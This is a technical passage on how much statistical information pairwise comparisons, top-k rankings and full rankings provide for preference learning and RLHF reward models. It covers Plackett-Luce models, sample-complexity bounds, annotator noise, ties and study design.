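A stage's trace is below 1, so when the options are equally good, no single pick is worth more than two random pairs. Choosing the best of 100 responses implies 99 comparisons but is worth only 1.98 random pairs. Adding options to a single-best question soon adds little information, whereas each extra rank in a large set is worth almost as much as the one before. This agrees with Saha and Gopalan's theoretical result that ranking m options may gather information m times faster than naming the winner. In a set of four, the later stages have fewer competitors, so the top-2 ranking is worth 1.89 times as much as the single-best label rather than twice as much.

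A top-2 ranking loses its advantage over pairs when the set is large enough. An annotator who reads nine responses could have judged an average of 4.5 pairs with the same amount of reading. Naming the best of the nine gives as much information as 1.78 pairs, and ranking the top two gives as much as 3.53, so pairs are more informative in both cases. Ranking the top three is worth 5.24 pairs, and a full order is worth 12.3, about a third of the 36 pairs it implies. As a rough rule for large sets of similar quality, a ranking has to cover about a quarter of the options before it provides more information per response read than pairs do.

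By this measure, full rankings keep improving as they get longer. A ranking of n equally good options has a trace of n − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), so the trace per option approaches 1, compared with 1/4 for a pair. A long ranking can therefore give at most four times as much information per option read as a pair. Hajek and colleagues simulated this with 1,024 items, cutting full rankings into shorter ones of equal length so that every dataset involved the same amount of reading. Going from the longest rankings to pairs increased the squared error of the estimates roughly fourfold when all the items were equally good, and about sixfold when the utilities were spread evenly between −2 and 2.

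The number of responses an annotator reads doesn't measure the effort of sorting them. Judging two pairs takes two decisions, while fully ranking nine responses can take many more, so a study also needs to measure the time an annotator spends on each answer.

### Where the extra signal goes

With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an extra rank is more useful for some comparisons than for others. D is the best response in only 10% of single-best answers but appears in about 23% of top-2 rankings. Among 1,000 single-best answers, about 400 name A and 100 name D, and the logarithm of the ratio of these counts is the estimate of how far A leads D. The small count causes most of the uncertainty. For N answers, the variance of the estimated difference between options i and j is about

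(1/p(i) + 1/p(j)) / N,

or (2.5 + 10)/N for A and D. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) contains a related lower bound, in which the number of winner-only answers needed can grow in proportion to one over the smallest winning probability.

When annotators also name their second choice, D usually competes again, with one stronger rival gone. If A came first, D's chance of winning rises from 1/10 to 1/6. Even a second loss is evidence about how far D trails the others. Adding the information matrices from each stage and inverting the total gives the following variances for one answer. These must be divided by the number of answers collected.

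| Estimated difference | Single best | Top two | Full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5.83 | 3.60 | 3.15 |
| A over D | 12.50 | 5.98 | 4.04 |
| C over D | 15.00 | 6.62 | 3.75 |

Adding a second rank reduces the variance by 38% for A and B and by 56% for C and D. Adding a third reduces it by a further 12% and 43%, respectively. Longer rankings therefore mostly improve the estimates for the weaker responses. The third rank adds relatively little for an analyst who only needs to know whether A or B is the best explanation. It is more useful for training a reward model, which also has to give low scores to bad responses.

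When the responses differ moderately in quality, a single-best label is worth 1.37 random pairs, a top-2 ranking 2.80 and a full order 3.99, averaged over all six differences. The values for equally good responses were 1.5, 2.83 and 3.83, so the comparison between formats hardly changes.

### When utilities are far apart

When responses differ greatly in weight, the later ranks can contain nearly all the information. Suppose one response to a mathematics question is correct and the other three are equally wrong, with weights of 100, 1, 1 and 1. Almost every annotator picks the correct response first, so the first stage has a trace of only 0.06. The second and third stages, which compare the three wrong responses, have traces of about 0.65 and 0.50, but their information concerns only how the wrong responses compare with each other.

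If instead three responses are equally good and one is terrible, with weights of 100, 100, 100 and 1, the traces are about 0.67, 0.51 and 0.02. The third stage usually compares a good response with the terrible one, so its result is almost certain. Asking for a full order would therefore add very little information beyond the top two.

If every response is far better than the next, the weaker response almost never wins, so all the stages are predictable and every format carries little information about the size of the gaps. Hajek and colleagues bound this loss. In terms of weights, each stage keeps at least a fraction of the information it would carry with equal utilities, and that fraction is the smallest weight divided by the largest. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, at least a quarter of the information remains.

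In the simulation with 1,024 items, long rankings were nevertheless more useful relative to random pairs when utilities were spread out. Many random pairs match a very good item with a very bad one, so their results are predictable. A long ranking also compares each item with others of similar quality, including items near the bottom after the better ones have been ranked.

An analyst usually has to choose the questions before knowing the utilities, so Vermeulen and colleagues draw 100 plausible sets of parameters and look for questions that do well on average across them. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, use a lower bound on the information that does not depend on the unknown utilities. Both methods judge a set of questions by the determinant of an information matrix, which depends on both how precise each estimate is and how the estimates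 are related.

### Predicted and measured gains

Utilities often depend on shared features. A car's utility may depend on its price and range, and a reward model computes every score from the same parameters. If the utilities are v = Xβ, where each row of X lists one option's features and β contains the feature weights, one stage gives information Xᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)X about β. An extra rank still cannot reduce the total information, but it may add nothing. For example, if the last two options have identical features, their order gives no information about β.

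Vermeulen and colleagues simulated 50 respondents who each ranked nine sets of four products, and estimated eight parameters from the answers. With questions designed for ranking, a measure of the average variance per parameter fell from 0.345 when only the best product was used to 0.176 with the top two and 0.118 with the full order. Judging by the errors in the simulated estimates, accuracy improved by about 60% from the second rank and 30% from the third. They estimated that a top-2 survey would need 38% fewer respondents than a single-best survey, and a full ranking another 23% fewer. These figures do not allow for fatigue or carelessness, because the simulated respondents followed the ranking model exactly.

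Robinson and colleagues tested the gains in an online experiment with 2,837 participants, who judged hypothetical candidates for the US House of Representatives. The candidates' age, party, career and other characteristics varied at random. Each participant completed four rounds with two, four or six candidates per round. Compared with pairs, full rankings of four reduced the standard errors by 42% and rankings of six by 55%. The equal-utility calculation had predicted reductions of 47% and 61%. In terms of variance, the measured reductions mean that a ranking of four was about as informative as 3.0 pairs and a ranking of six about as informative as 4.9, although these rankings imply 6 and 15 pairwise comparisons. The researchers attribute the shortfall from the predictions to correlation between the same person's answers, which the calculation does not account for.

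The rankings also gave more precision for the same amount of reading. One ranking of six candidates produced standard errors 30% smaller than three separate pairs, which corresponds to about twice as much information. Ranking took longer per round, but participants who ranked four candidates still provided 32% more precision per minute than those who judged pairs, and those who ranked six provided 42% more.

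The effect was smaller in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 2,211 participants. Four rankings of three candidates reduced the standard errors by 12% compared with six paired comparisons. Their paper compares this with a predicted reduction of 33%, which assumes the same number of rounds. For four rounds against six, the formula predicts 18%, so the result was closer to the theory than the paper's comparison suggests.

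A separate measure of preference suggests that the lower ranks contained real judgements. Participants in the larger experiment also rated how likely they were to vote for each candidate, from 0 to 100. The correlation between a person's choices and ratings was 0.47 for pairs, 0.60 for rankings of four and 0.65 for rankings of six. When the researchers used only the top choice from each ranking, the correlation stayed between 0.43 and 0.47.

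## What has been proved about the number of answers needed

Fisher information describes how precise the estimates become when there are many answers. Theorists also study the sample complexity of ranking, which is the number of answers an algorithm needs to produce a sufficiently accurate ranking. A ranking is sufficiently accurate if its errors stay within a tolerance ε, and the algorithm may exceed that tolerance with only a small probability δ. Researchers call an algorithm that meets this target probably approximately correct, or PAC.

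A complete result consists of two proofs. The upper bound shows that a particular algorithm reaches the target within a certain number of answers. The lower bound shows that, for at least one difficult set of utilities, no algorithm can reach it with far fewer. If the two bounds grow in the same way, they establish a rate, for example that halving ε quadruples the number of answers, but not the number itself, because rates ignore constant factors. The bounds apply to the number of answers rather than human effort, so ranking nine responses counts the same as comparing two.

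### Full rankings compared with single-best labels

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli compare the two extremes in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*. Every question shows the same n options. In one version people rank all of them, and in the other they name only the winner. The algorithm has to recover the order of the utilities, not their values.

The error measure is called ε-accuracy. A ranking is ε-accurate if every pair it puts in the wrong order has utilities less than ε apart. The four explanations of the blue sky, A to D, have utilities of about 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. If ε = 0.5, the ranking "A, C, B, D" is acceptable because the only misplaced pair is B and C, which are about 0.41 apart. A ranking with C above A is not acceptable because they are about 0.69 apart.

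Let V be an upper limit on the variance of the noise, and let P_min be the probability that the weakest option wins. When ε is small compared with the noise, the number of answers needed in the worst case grows as

V/ε² for full rankings, and
V/(P_min ε²) for single-best labels.

Both rates also include a logarithmic factor, which grows slowly as δ gets smaller. The upper and lower bounds match apart from such factors.

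The ratio V/ε² compares the noise with the smallest gap that the algorithm has to detect. If every noise draw doubles, V quadruples, and so does the number of answers needed. Multiplying the utilities, the noise and ε by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, as it should, because the rankings don't change either.

The number of options hardly affects the rate for full rankings. It affects the rate for single-best labels much more, because the weakest of n options wins at most one time in n. The single-best rate is therefore at least n times the full-ranking rate. Fisher information gives nearly the same ratio when the options are equally good. With 100 such options, the variance of an estimated difference is 200 for one single-best label and about 2.1 for one full ranking.

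The theorems assume that each option gets an independent noise draw from the same log-concave distribution, so they do not require the Plackett-Luce model. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards, which gives the distribution a single peak and no heavy tails. The normal, logistic, Gumbel, Laplace and uniform distributions are all log-concave. The algorithms need an upper limit on the variance of the noise, but not its exact distribution. For single-best labels, the theorems also require every option to have some chance of winning. This can fail with uniform noise, where an option far enough behind the leader never wins.

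### Why rare winners are the bottleneck

Suppose one response to a prompt is excellent and is chosen as best 98% of the time, while two weak responses are chosen 1.1% and 0.9% of the time. The weak responses differ in utility by about 0.2. Among 1,000 single-best labels, about 980 name the excellent response and provide no evidence about which weak response is better. The remaining 20 split roughly 11 to 9, which could easily be chance. A full ranking always orders the two weak responses, so among 1,000 full rankings, the better one ranks higher about 550 times, which is fairly strong evidence.

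Alovisetti and colleagues prove their lower bound by comparing two problems. In both, one option nearly always wins and two weak options differ in utility by ε, but the weak options' utilities are swapped in the second problem. An accurate algorithm has to give different rankings for the two problems. The strong option wins with the same probability in both, so only the rare answers that name a weak option can help tell them apart. If weak options win half as often, any accurate algorithm needs twice as many answers.

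The same difficulty appears in the upper bound. The single-best algorithm counts how often each option wins and ranks the options by their shares of the wins. Under Gumbel noise, the utility gap between two options is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, so shares of 2% and 1% imply the same gap as 20% and 10%. The algorithm therefore continues until it has estimated every share to within a fixed fraction of that share's value. Estimating a share of 50% with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes 100 answers, while a share of 1% takes 9,900.

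The full-ranking algorithm splits each ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies and keeps a separate tally for every pair. Once all the tallies are precise enough, it draws an arrow from one option to another wherever the first has clearly won more than half of their comparisons. It then outputs any order that agrees with all the arrows. The proof holds even though comparisons from one ranking depend on each other, because the results within any one tally come from different rankings.

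Upper and lower bounds that grow at the same rate can still differ by a very large constant factor. If the noise in the blue-sky example is standard Gumbel noise, the algorithms are given its variance, ε is 0.4 and δ is 0.05, the published stopping rules require about 17,000 full rankings or about 2.4 million single-best labels. The lower bound proves only that some problem with this much noise needs about two full rankings. Variances calculated from Fisher information suggest that an analyst who knows the noise is Gumbel could recognise any gap of 0.4 with similar confidence from about 150 full rankings or 540 single-best labels. Part of this difference arises because the stopping rules are not given the shape of the noise, and much of the rest comes from conservative inequalities in the proofs. Since Alovisetti and colleagues report no experiments, their results are better evidence about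 what makes ranking hard than about how much data to collect.

They leave the formats between the two extremes as an open problem. A top-k ranking puts two weak options in order whenever at least one of them is in the top k. In the example with one excellent response, asking for the top two would remove the bottleneck. If there were two excellent responses, they would take nearly all the places in a top-2 ranking, and the weak ones would again be hard to tell apart. This suggests that the necessary k depends on how many options are much better than the rest, but establishing matching upper and lower bounds would require a new proof.

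### Ranking a large pool a few options at a time

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, prove a theorem for top-k rankings in a different task, which is to rank a pool of N options that is too large to show all at once. For each question, the algorithm uses earlier answers to choose n options and receives a ranking of the best k. (In the paper, N, n and k are written as n, k and m.) The theorem assumes that the answers follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, with the weights scaled so that the best option has a weight of 1. The final ranking must not reverse any pair whose weights differ by ε or more.

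The number of answers needed grows as

N/(kε²) × log(N/δ).

Asking for a ranking of the top five options instead of only the best one reduces the number of answers needed roughly fivefold. The lower bound on this number grows at the same rate, but it covers only symmetric algorithms, whose output does not depend on how the options are labelled.

The formula does not depend on the number of options shown. If people name only the winner, an algorithm learns no faster, in the worst case, from questions with 50 options than from questions with two. Saha and Gopalan explain that a larger set tests more options at once but makes it harder for any particular good option to win.

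One of their algorithms, Beat-the-Pivot, makes it easier to see where the k comes from. It works in four steps:

1. Find an option that is close to the best in the pool. This is the pivot.
2. Divide the other options into groups of n − 1 and add the pivot to each group.
3. Ask about each group repeatedly, and count how often each option finishes above or below the pivot.
4. Rank the whole pool by the share of these comparisons that each option wins.

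The algorithm never has to compare options from different groups directly. Because the Plackett-Luce model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, an option's odds of beating the pivot are the same whichever other options are in the group. The same property lets the algorithm use incomplete rankings. If neither the option nor the pivot makes the top k, the answer leaves their tally unchanged. If at least one does, the option beats the pivot with the same probability as in a direct comparison.

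The pivot is close to the best option in its group, so it appears in the top k in at least about k/n of the answers. Each group therefore needs a number of questions proportional to n/k. There are about N/n groups, so the total is proportional to (N/n) × (n/k) = N/k.

Saha and Gopalan had found the same dependence on N and k for the simpler task of picking one near-best option. Their rate contains log(1/δ) instead of log(N/δ), so ranking the whole pool takes only a logarithmic factor more answers than finding one such option. The comparison is approximate because the two tasks have different measures of error. In the simpler task, the chosen option has to beat the true best with a probability above 1/2 − ε.

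Saha and Gopalan's results for ranking partly agree with those of Alovisetti and colleagues. If every question shows the whole pool, n equals N, and Saha and Gopalan's rate for full rankings becomes 1/ε², apart from the logarithmic factor. Like V/ε², this rate does not grow in proportion to the number of options. For single-best labels, Saha and Gopalan's rate is N/ε², which matches V/(P_min ε²) up to a constant when all the options are equally good. The theorems differ when some options are very weak, because P_min is then much smaller than 1/N.

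This difference comes from how they measure error. Suppose two weak options have weights of 0.02 and 0.01, while the best has a weight of 1. The weights differ by only 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the algorithm may put them in either order. But their utilities differ by log 2, or 0.69, so reversing them would be an error under ε-accuracy with a tolerance of 0.5. Alovisetti and colleagues point out that an error measure based on weights penalizes mistakes among low-utility options much less, which hides the difficulty that rare winners cause. Reducing the weight tolerance to 0.01 would force the algorithm to put these two options in the right order, but would multiply the number of answers in Saha and Gopalan's bound by 25.

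Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A recommendation system that shows people their likely favourites can usually ignore the order of two poor options. Errors in utility matter more for a reward model, which must also score poor responses because the policy may produce many of them early in training.

The fivefold saving from a top-5 ranking also looks different if one counts the options people read. Each answer requires reading n options, so total reading grows as nN/(kε²). Single-best labels on sets of ten therefore require about five times as much reading as pairs, if the constants are similar. With full rankings, k equals n, so total reading grows as N/ε² regardless of set size. By this count, Saha and Gopalan's theorem supports ranking a substantial share of the options shown, but it provides no reason to prefer long full rankings to short ones.

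### Independent comparisons inside a ranking

A simple method extends theorems about pairs to rankings. Wang, Liu and Jin showed in 2023 that a full ranking of n options yields n/2 independent comparisons, rounded down. The analyst divides the options into non-overlapping pairs and reads the winner of each from the ranking. If the pairs are A with B and C with D, the ranking "B, D, A, C" gives B over A and D over C.

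The results are independent because each one depends only on the noise of its own two options. If A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probability that A finishes above B and C finishes above D is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. The argument works for the Plackett-Luce model and any other random utility model with independent noise for each option. The analyst has to choose the pairs before looking at the ranking, for example at random. If the analyst paired first place with second and third with fourth after seeing the ranking, the results of the comparisons would be known in advance.

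Any algorithm with a proven guarantee for pairs can use these comparisons, and a ranking of eight options supplies four of them. If the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, collecting one ranking of eight per question instead of one pair halves that error.

However, the method discards much of the ranking. A full ranking of four equally good responses is worth 3.83 random pairs, but the method keeps only two. With nine responses, the ranking is worth 12.3 pairs and the method keeps four. An annotator could have judged those four pairs separately by reading eight responses instead of nine. The argument therefore guarantees more comparisons per answer, but no advantage for the same amount of reading. It also doesn't directly apply to shorter rankings, since a top-2 ranking of "B, A" would leave C and D unordered.

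### Guarantees that improve with longer rankings

RLHF needs a different kind of theorem because its goal is a policy that gives good responses to many prompts. Several theorists have bounded the error of methods that learn from rankings, but until recently these bounds did not improve as the rankings got longer. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, collect the earlier results and prove a bound that improves with ranking length.

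In their setting, each of T questions begins with a prompt drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The algorithm chooses up to a set number of responses from a list, and an annotator ranks all the chosen responses according to the Plackett-Luce model. Each response has d known features, and its utility is a weighted sum of these features. At the end, the algorithm outputs a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated utility for each prompt. The error is the average true utility lost by using this policy instead of always picking the best response.

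The table gives the main part of each bound for questions with n responses, leaving out constants and logarithms. It covers work by Zhu and colleagues, work by Thekumparampil and colleagues, and a 2024 result by Mukherjee and colleagues for prompts with a given list of candidate answers. B is an upper limit on the length of the feature-weight vector.

| Result | How the questions are chosen | Error measured | Bound | Effect of raising n from 2 to 8 |
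|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed dataset | Utility lost by the policy | exp(B) n² √(d/T) | 16 times larger |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Algorithm chooses the prompts | Prediction error | exp(B) n³ d/√T | 64 times larger |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | Algorithm chooses the option sets | Prediction error | exp(B) n³ d/√T | 64 times larger |
| Lee and colleagues | Random prompts, algorithm chooses the responses | Utility lost by the policy | d/√(nT) | Half as large |

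The bounds cover different problems, so their sizes cannot be compared directly, but whether each one rises or falls is still informative. A bound limits how large the error can be, and the actual error may be much smaller, so a bound that rises with n is not evidence that longer rankings do harm. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, an extra stage can never reduce the information in a ranking, so the earlier bounds grow because of how the proofs work, not because of what annotators' answers contain.

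Lee and colleagues' algorithm is called M-AUPO, short for Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization. It keeps an estimate of the feature weights and a record of which combinations of features earlier rankings have tested. For each new prompt, it starts with the pair of responses whose comparison would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It then repeatedly adds the response that most increases the average uncertainty per response, stopping when every further addition would lower this average or when the set is full. A response nearly identical to one already in the set tends to bring little new information, so the algorithm may leave it out.

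The quantity that M-AUPO maximises is closely related to Fisher information. It adds up the information from the stages of the ranking, gives more weight to feature combinations that earlier questions tested poorly, and divides by the number of responses shown. For equally good responses with unrelated, equally uncertain features, it is 0.48 for a set of four and 0.25 for a pair. This is the same ratio as in the calculation of information per response read. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but adding responses one by one avoids checking every combination.

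If the t-th question shows n(t) responses, the bound is

(d/T) × √(1/n(1) + 1/n(2) + … + 1/n(T)).

When every question has n responses, the sum is T/n and the bound simplifies to d/√(nT), which the paper writes as d/√(TK), using K for n. Going from pairs to sets of eight responses halves the bound for the same number of answers, or gives the same bound with a quarter as many answers.

The product nT is also the total number of responses that annotators read. A thousand rankings of eight responses and four thousand pairs both involve reading 8,000 responses, so the bound is the same for both. The theorem therefore proves that longer rankings are worth more per answer, but not that they are worth more per response read. In the Fisher information calculation, longer rankings did have an advantage per response read, of up to a factor of four over pairs, but the bound ignores constants and so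 cannot show this.

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of d/(n√T), which is √n times smaller than their upper bound. The bounds don't settle whether the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/√n or faster. Fisher information suggests 1/√n. The trace of each stage's information stays below 1, so the total information grows at most in proportion to n, and an estimate's error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the information.

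Lee and colleagues' second improvement is to remove the factor exp(B), which is already about 148 when B is 5, from the main term of the bound. Earlier bounds include this factor to account for the nearly certain answers that large utility gaps produce. They remove it by dividing the questions into a warm-up period and the rest. This division is only in the proof, so the algorithm needs no separate warm-up.

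The theorem requires Gumbel noise, a stronger assumption than Alovisetti and colleagues make about the noise, and adds the assumption that utility is linear in a fixed list of features. In practice, a reward model's features usually change during training. The theorem also covers only complete rankings of the responses shown, so it doesn't give a rate for top-k rankings that leave some responses unranked.

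In experiments on synthetic and real-world datasets, Lee and colleagues report that M-AUPO performed better as the sets got larger and outperformed existing methods. They tested learning from each ranking with the full Plackett-Luce formula and by splitting the ranking into pairs, and the version with pairs performed better. The proof by Zhu and colleagues that the full formula is more precise in large samples doesn't cover this case, because it applies to estimates that maximise the likelihood of all the data, while M-AUPO makes small updates after each answer. For a ranking of eight responses, it makes 8 updates with the full formula and 28 with pairs, so the two versions differ in how they are optimised as well as in the loss they use.

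## Deciding how many options to show and how many to have ranked

Most of the results so far assume that people choose their third-best response as carefully as their best, but someone designing the questions cannot rely on that. Each extra option takes time to read, each extra rank takes another decision, and the later decisions may be worse.

### What to ask

The number of options shown, n, determines how much the annotator has to read. A larger n also makes sorting harder, because an annotator on the ninth response may have forgotten the second and have to go back to it. Even an annotator with a perfect memory and an efficient method needs three comparisons to find the best of four responses, up to four to find the top two in order, and up to five to rank them all. With nine responses, the numbers are 8, 11 and 19.

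Fully ranking four equally good responses therefore takes up to five comparisons and gives as much information as 3.83 random pairs, while two separate pairs take two comparisons and give as much as 2. The full ranking still gives more information per minute unless one comparison takes more than about three times as long as reading one response. Annotators usually spend a lot of time reading long chatbot answers, which favours rankings. With short slogans or thumbnails, comparing them could take most of the time.

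A poor choice of k wastes less effort than a poor choice of how many responses to show, because the annotator has already read them all. With four responses, each rank after the first takes about one more comparison. One compromise is to ask for up to k ranks and let annotators stop early, since the ranking formula can use a different k for each answer. But people probably stop when the remaining responses are hard to tell apart, so the data overrepresents easy choices.

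A "no preference" button causes the same problem. Suppose B's utility is 1 higher than A's, and an annotator declares a tie whenever the two utilities, with noise added, differ by less than 1. B then wins 50% of the comparisons, A wins 12%, and 38% are ties. An analyst who discards the ties sees B win 81% of the rest and estimates a lead of 1.43 instead of 1. A model with an explicit threshold for ties avoids this exaggeration but has one more parameter to estimate. Forbidding ties also avoids it, but annotators then spend time on choices that are nearly random.

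People use ties when they can. Allison and Christakis analysed a questionnaire that asked physicians to rank eight life-sustaining therapies and to give the same number to any that deserved the same rank. Of the 413 physicians whose answers the analysis could use, 203 gave at least one tie. Another 53 ranked all eight therapies as equal, which gives no information about the differences between them.

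Allison and Christakis assume that a tie hides a real order, so they add up the probabilities of the possible orders, as for an unordered top two. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the answer "A first, B and C tied, D last" has probability 0.133 + 0.1 = 0.233. They also tried a faster approximation common in statistics packages. It took 5 seconds instead of 60, but it pulled the estimates closer together, reducing their standard deviation from 0.76 to 0.60. Software that accepts ties may use such an approximation by default, so it's worth checking the settings.

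Under Gumbel noise, asking for the top k in order adds little information. If four responses are equally good, an ordered top two is worth 2.83 random pairs and an unordered top two is worth 2.72. For the top three of nine, the values are 5.24 and 5.17. The order adds little because two responses that both beat the rest probably both had lucky draws, and luck then largely decides which comes first. With weights of 4 and 3, A beats B 57% of the time in a direct comparison but only 54% of the time when both are in the top two of the four. The order is more informative under normal noise, where it adds about 15% to the value of a top-2 answer.

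Annotators who pick the best response and then the runner-up already know the order of the two, so recording it takes them almost no extra effort. The order also lets the analyst check whether they made the second choice as carefully as the first, which is impossible with unordered answers.

The last choice is which responses to put in each set. Responses of similar quality are the most informative, but they are harder to tell apart and produce more ties. The sets also have to be linked by shared responses or features.

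### When noise grows with rank

Economists usually model declining care by scaling the utilities at each stage. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, introduced a model of this kind. Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, write out its likelihood, which in terms of utilities is

P(y1, …, yk | S) = the product over stages i = 1, …, k of exp(λ_i v(y_i)) / (the sum of exp(λ_i v(j)) over the options j still available at stage i).

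The first scale, λ_1, is fixed at 1, because otherwise doubling every λ and halving every utility would leave the probabilities unchanged. Setting λ_2 = 0.5 halves the utility differences in the second stage, which has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation of the noise. If all the scales equal 1, the formula reduces to the Plackett-Luce model.

The four explanations of the blue sky have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. If A comes first, B's chance of coming second is 3/6, or 0.50. Halving the utilities replaces the remaining weights with their square roots, 1.73, 1.41 and 1, which lowers B's chance to 1.73/4.15, or 0.42.

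The loss of information is larger because each slope of the log-probability is now multiplied by λ, which multiplies the Fisher information by λ². When the utilities are equal, the choice probabilities don't depend on λ, so a stage with λ = 0.5 carries exactly a quarter of its usual information. A top-2 ranking of four responses then carries as much information as 1.5 + 1.33/4 = 1.83 random pairs, slightly less than the two pairs an annotator could have judged by reading the same four responses.

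An analyst who ignores the change in λ also gets the wrong utilities. Suppose people's first choices follow the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, their second choices have λ = 0.5, and the analyst fits the ordinary Plackett-Luce formula to a very large number of top-2 rankings.

| Option | True utility | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

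The order of the options stays the same, but A's lead over D shrinks by about a quarter because the fit is a compromise between careful first choices and noisier second ones. More data would not correct this. In this example, fitting only the first choices gives the correct utilities, and by a rough calculation it estimates A's lead over D with a smaller average squared error than the misfitted top-2 rankings once there are more than about 50 answers.

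Carelessness can also mean occasional random picks. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) describes a "queue jumping" model by Nicholls and colleagues, in which each place has a fixed probability p of going to a randomly chosen remaining option. Their model otherwise follows a partial order, but random picks can also be combined with Plackett-Luce choices. If p = 0.5 in the second stage, B follows A with probability 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/2, which is again 0.42. The two kinds of noise give nearly the same probability here, but they differ when one response is far better than the others. If B's utility were 10 higher than C's and D's, B would fail to come second only 1.3% of the time with λ = 0.5, but a third of the time with random picks.

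### Testing for a change between ranks

The simplest test is to fit the stages separately, estimating one set of utilities from the first choices and another from the second choices, each time using only the options that were still available. If only λ changes between stages, every gap between utilities shrinks by the same factor. In the example above, A's utility exceeds D's by 1.39 in the first fit and by 0.69 in the second.

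A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the difference could be due to chance. The analyst adds the log-likelihoods of the separate fits, subtracts the log-likelihood of a single common fit and doubles the result. With four options and top-2 rankings, the separate fits have three extra parameters, so a value above 7.81 is significant at the 5% level. A narrower test adds only λ_2 to the common fit and has a threshold of 3.84. It is better at detecting a uniform loss of care but can miss other changes.

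Allison and Christakis ran a test of the broader kind on the physicians' rankings. They split the ranks between the fourth and fifth and let the value of each therapy differ between the early and late choices. The chi-square statistic was 74.3 with 7 degrees of freedom, far above the 5% threshold of 14.1, so the early and late ranks clearly differed. Carelessness in the late choices should have pushed all the estimated values towards zero, but their standard deviation fell only from 0.810 to 0.767. The pattern looked more like physicians valuing antibiotics more highly at later stages. Allison and Christakis also point out that differences between people can produce such a result even if nobody's preferences change during the ranking.

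Noise that doesn't follow the distribution the model assumes can produce it too, as Yan and Yoo (2014) showed in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. Their simulated respondents drew noise once for each of three options and then ranked the options perfectly by their totals. With Gumbel noise, the stage test wrongly rejected equal stages in about 5% of datasets, as intended. With normal noise, it rejected them in 20% of datasets with 100 respondents and 78% of those with 500. The average estimate of λ_2 was about 0.67, although no respondent had been careless. In a simulation with five options, 500 respondents and normal noise, the estimated scales fell from 1 to 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63.

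This happens because, under normal noise, B's lead over C counts for less once A has won. A λ below 1 is therefore evidence that the Plackett-Luce model fits the later ranks badly, and either the annotators or the model could be the cause. Nair and colleagues try to separate these explanations by adding stage scales to a ranking model with normal noise. If the scales return to about 1, the shape of the noise is the more likely cause. They argue that lower ranks may seem unreliable because of the logit model rather than because people find ranking difficult.

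### What studies of people have found

Doubts about lower ranks date to 1982, when Chapman and Staelin published a procedure for estimating a choice model from rankings. Yan and Yoo credit them with first reporting that the estimates can change significantly depending on how many ranks the analyst uses. Chapman and Staelin's remedy was to discard the ranks below a certain depth. Hausman and Ruud, studying demand for mobile and portable telephones, observed that the estimates often shrink steadily towards zero as lower ranks are added. Their scaled model keeps those ranks but gives them less influence. Many later researchers found the same shrinkage and attributed it to the mental effort of ranking. Yan and Yoo's simulations weaken that interpretation, because the model used in the early studies could produce the shrinkage by itself.

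In a more recent study, *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023) analysed rankings with real consequences, which San Francisco families submitted when applying for kindergarten places. They fitted their models to 5,115 households from 2017–18, who ranked an average of ten programmes out of 154, and tested the predictions on 4,329 households from the following year. Fitting separate models to different ranks, while keeping the models for neighbouring ranks similar, improved predictions of first choices but hardly improved predictions of lower ones.

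Letting each choice depend on the schools already listed worked much better, especially for the lower ranks. This suggests that the lower choices followed a pattern the simpler models had missed, since random choices would have left little to predict. But these parents were choosing their own child's school, and paid annotators who have already answered dozens of questions that day may behave differently.

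People also differ in how far down a list they can rank. In *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking*, van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007) sort respondents into hidden groups by ranking ability and estimate the groups and preferences jointly. In simulations and one application, this gave clearly more precise estimates than using first choices alone, provided some respondents could rank. In the later version, *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) warn that using complete rankings from people who cannot produce them may cause substantial bias. For a project with regular annotators, this suggests estimating λ for each person or group, because one average value would underweight careful annotators and overweight careless ones.

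### Time and agreement

There is little direct evidence on how long ranking takes compared with judging pairs. The best recent figures are the gains in precision per minute from Robinson and colleagues' election experiment, whose participants compared short profiles of candidates. These gains may not carry over to chatbot annotators, who may have to check several paragraphs for factual errors. The longer reading should favour rankings, but it also gives annotators more to remember.

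Agreement between annotators is hard to compare across formats. Suppose two equally careful annotators choose among four options with probabilities proportional to 4, 3, 2 and 1. They agree on 57% of randomly chosen pairs, 30% of single-best labels and 12% of ordered top-2 rankings. The percentages fall because each format has more possible answers than the last, so the drop doesn't reflect worse work.

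A fairer method is to collect some full rankings, split them into pairs, and compare how often annotators agree on each pair with how often other annotators agree when they see only that pair. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the two rates should match. Lower agreement within the rankings would suggest that the longer task makes people less careful. A pilot can compare both agreement and time taken by randomly assigning annotators to the two formats.

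### Choosing the sets by optimal design

A hundred candidate responses to one prompt can form 161,700 sets of three. Thekumparampil and colleagues choose which sets to show people before collecting any feedback. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them. A good selection of sets compares responses whose features differ in many directions, so that the feedback can be used to estimate every weight precisely.

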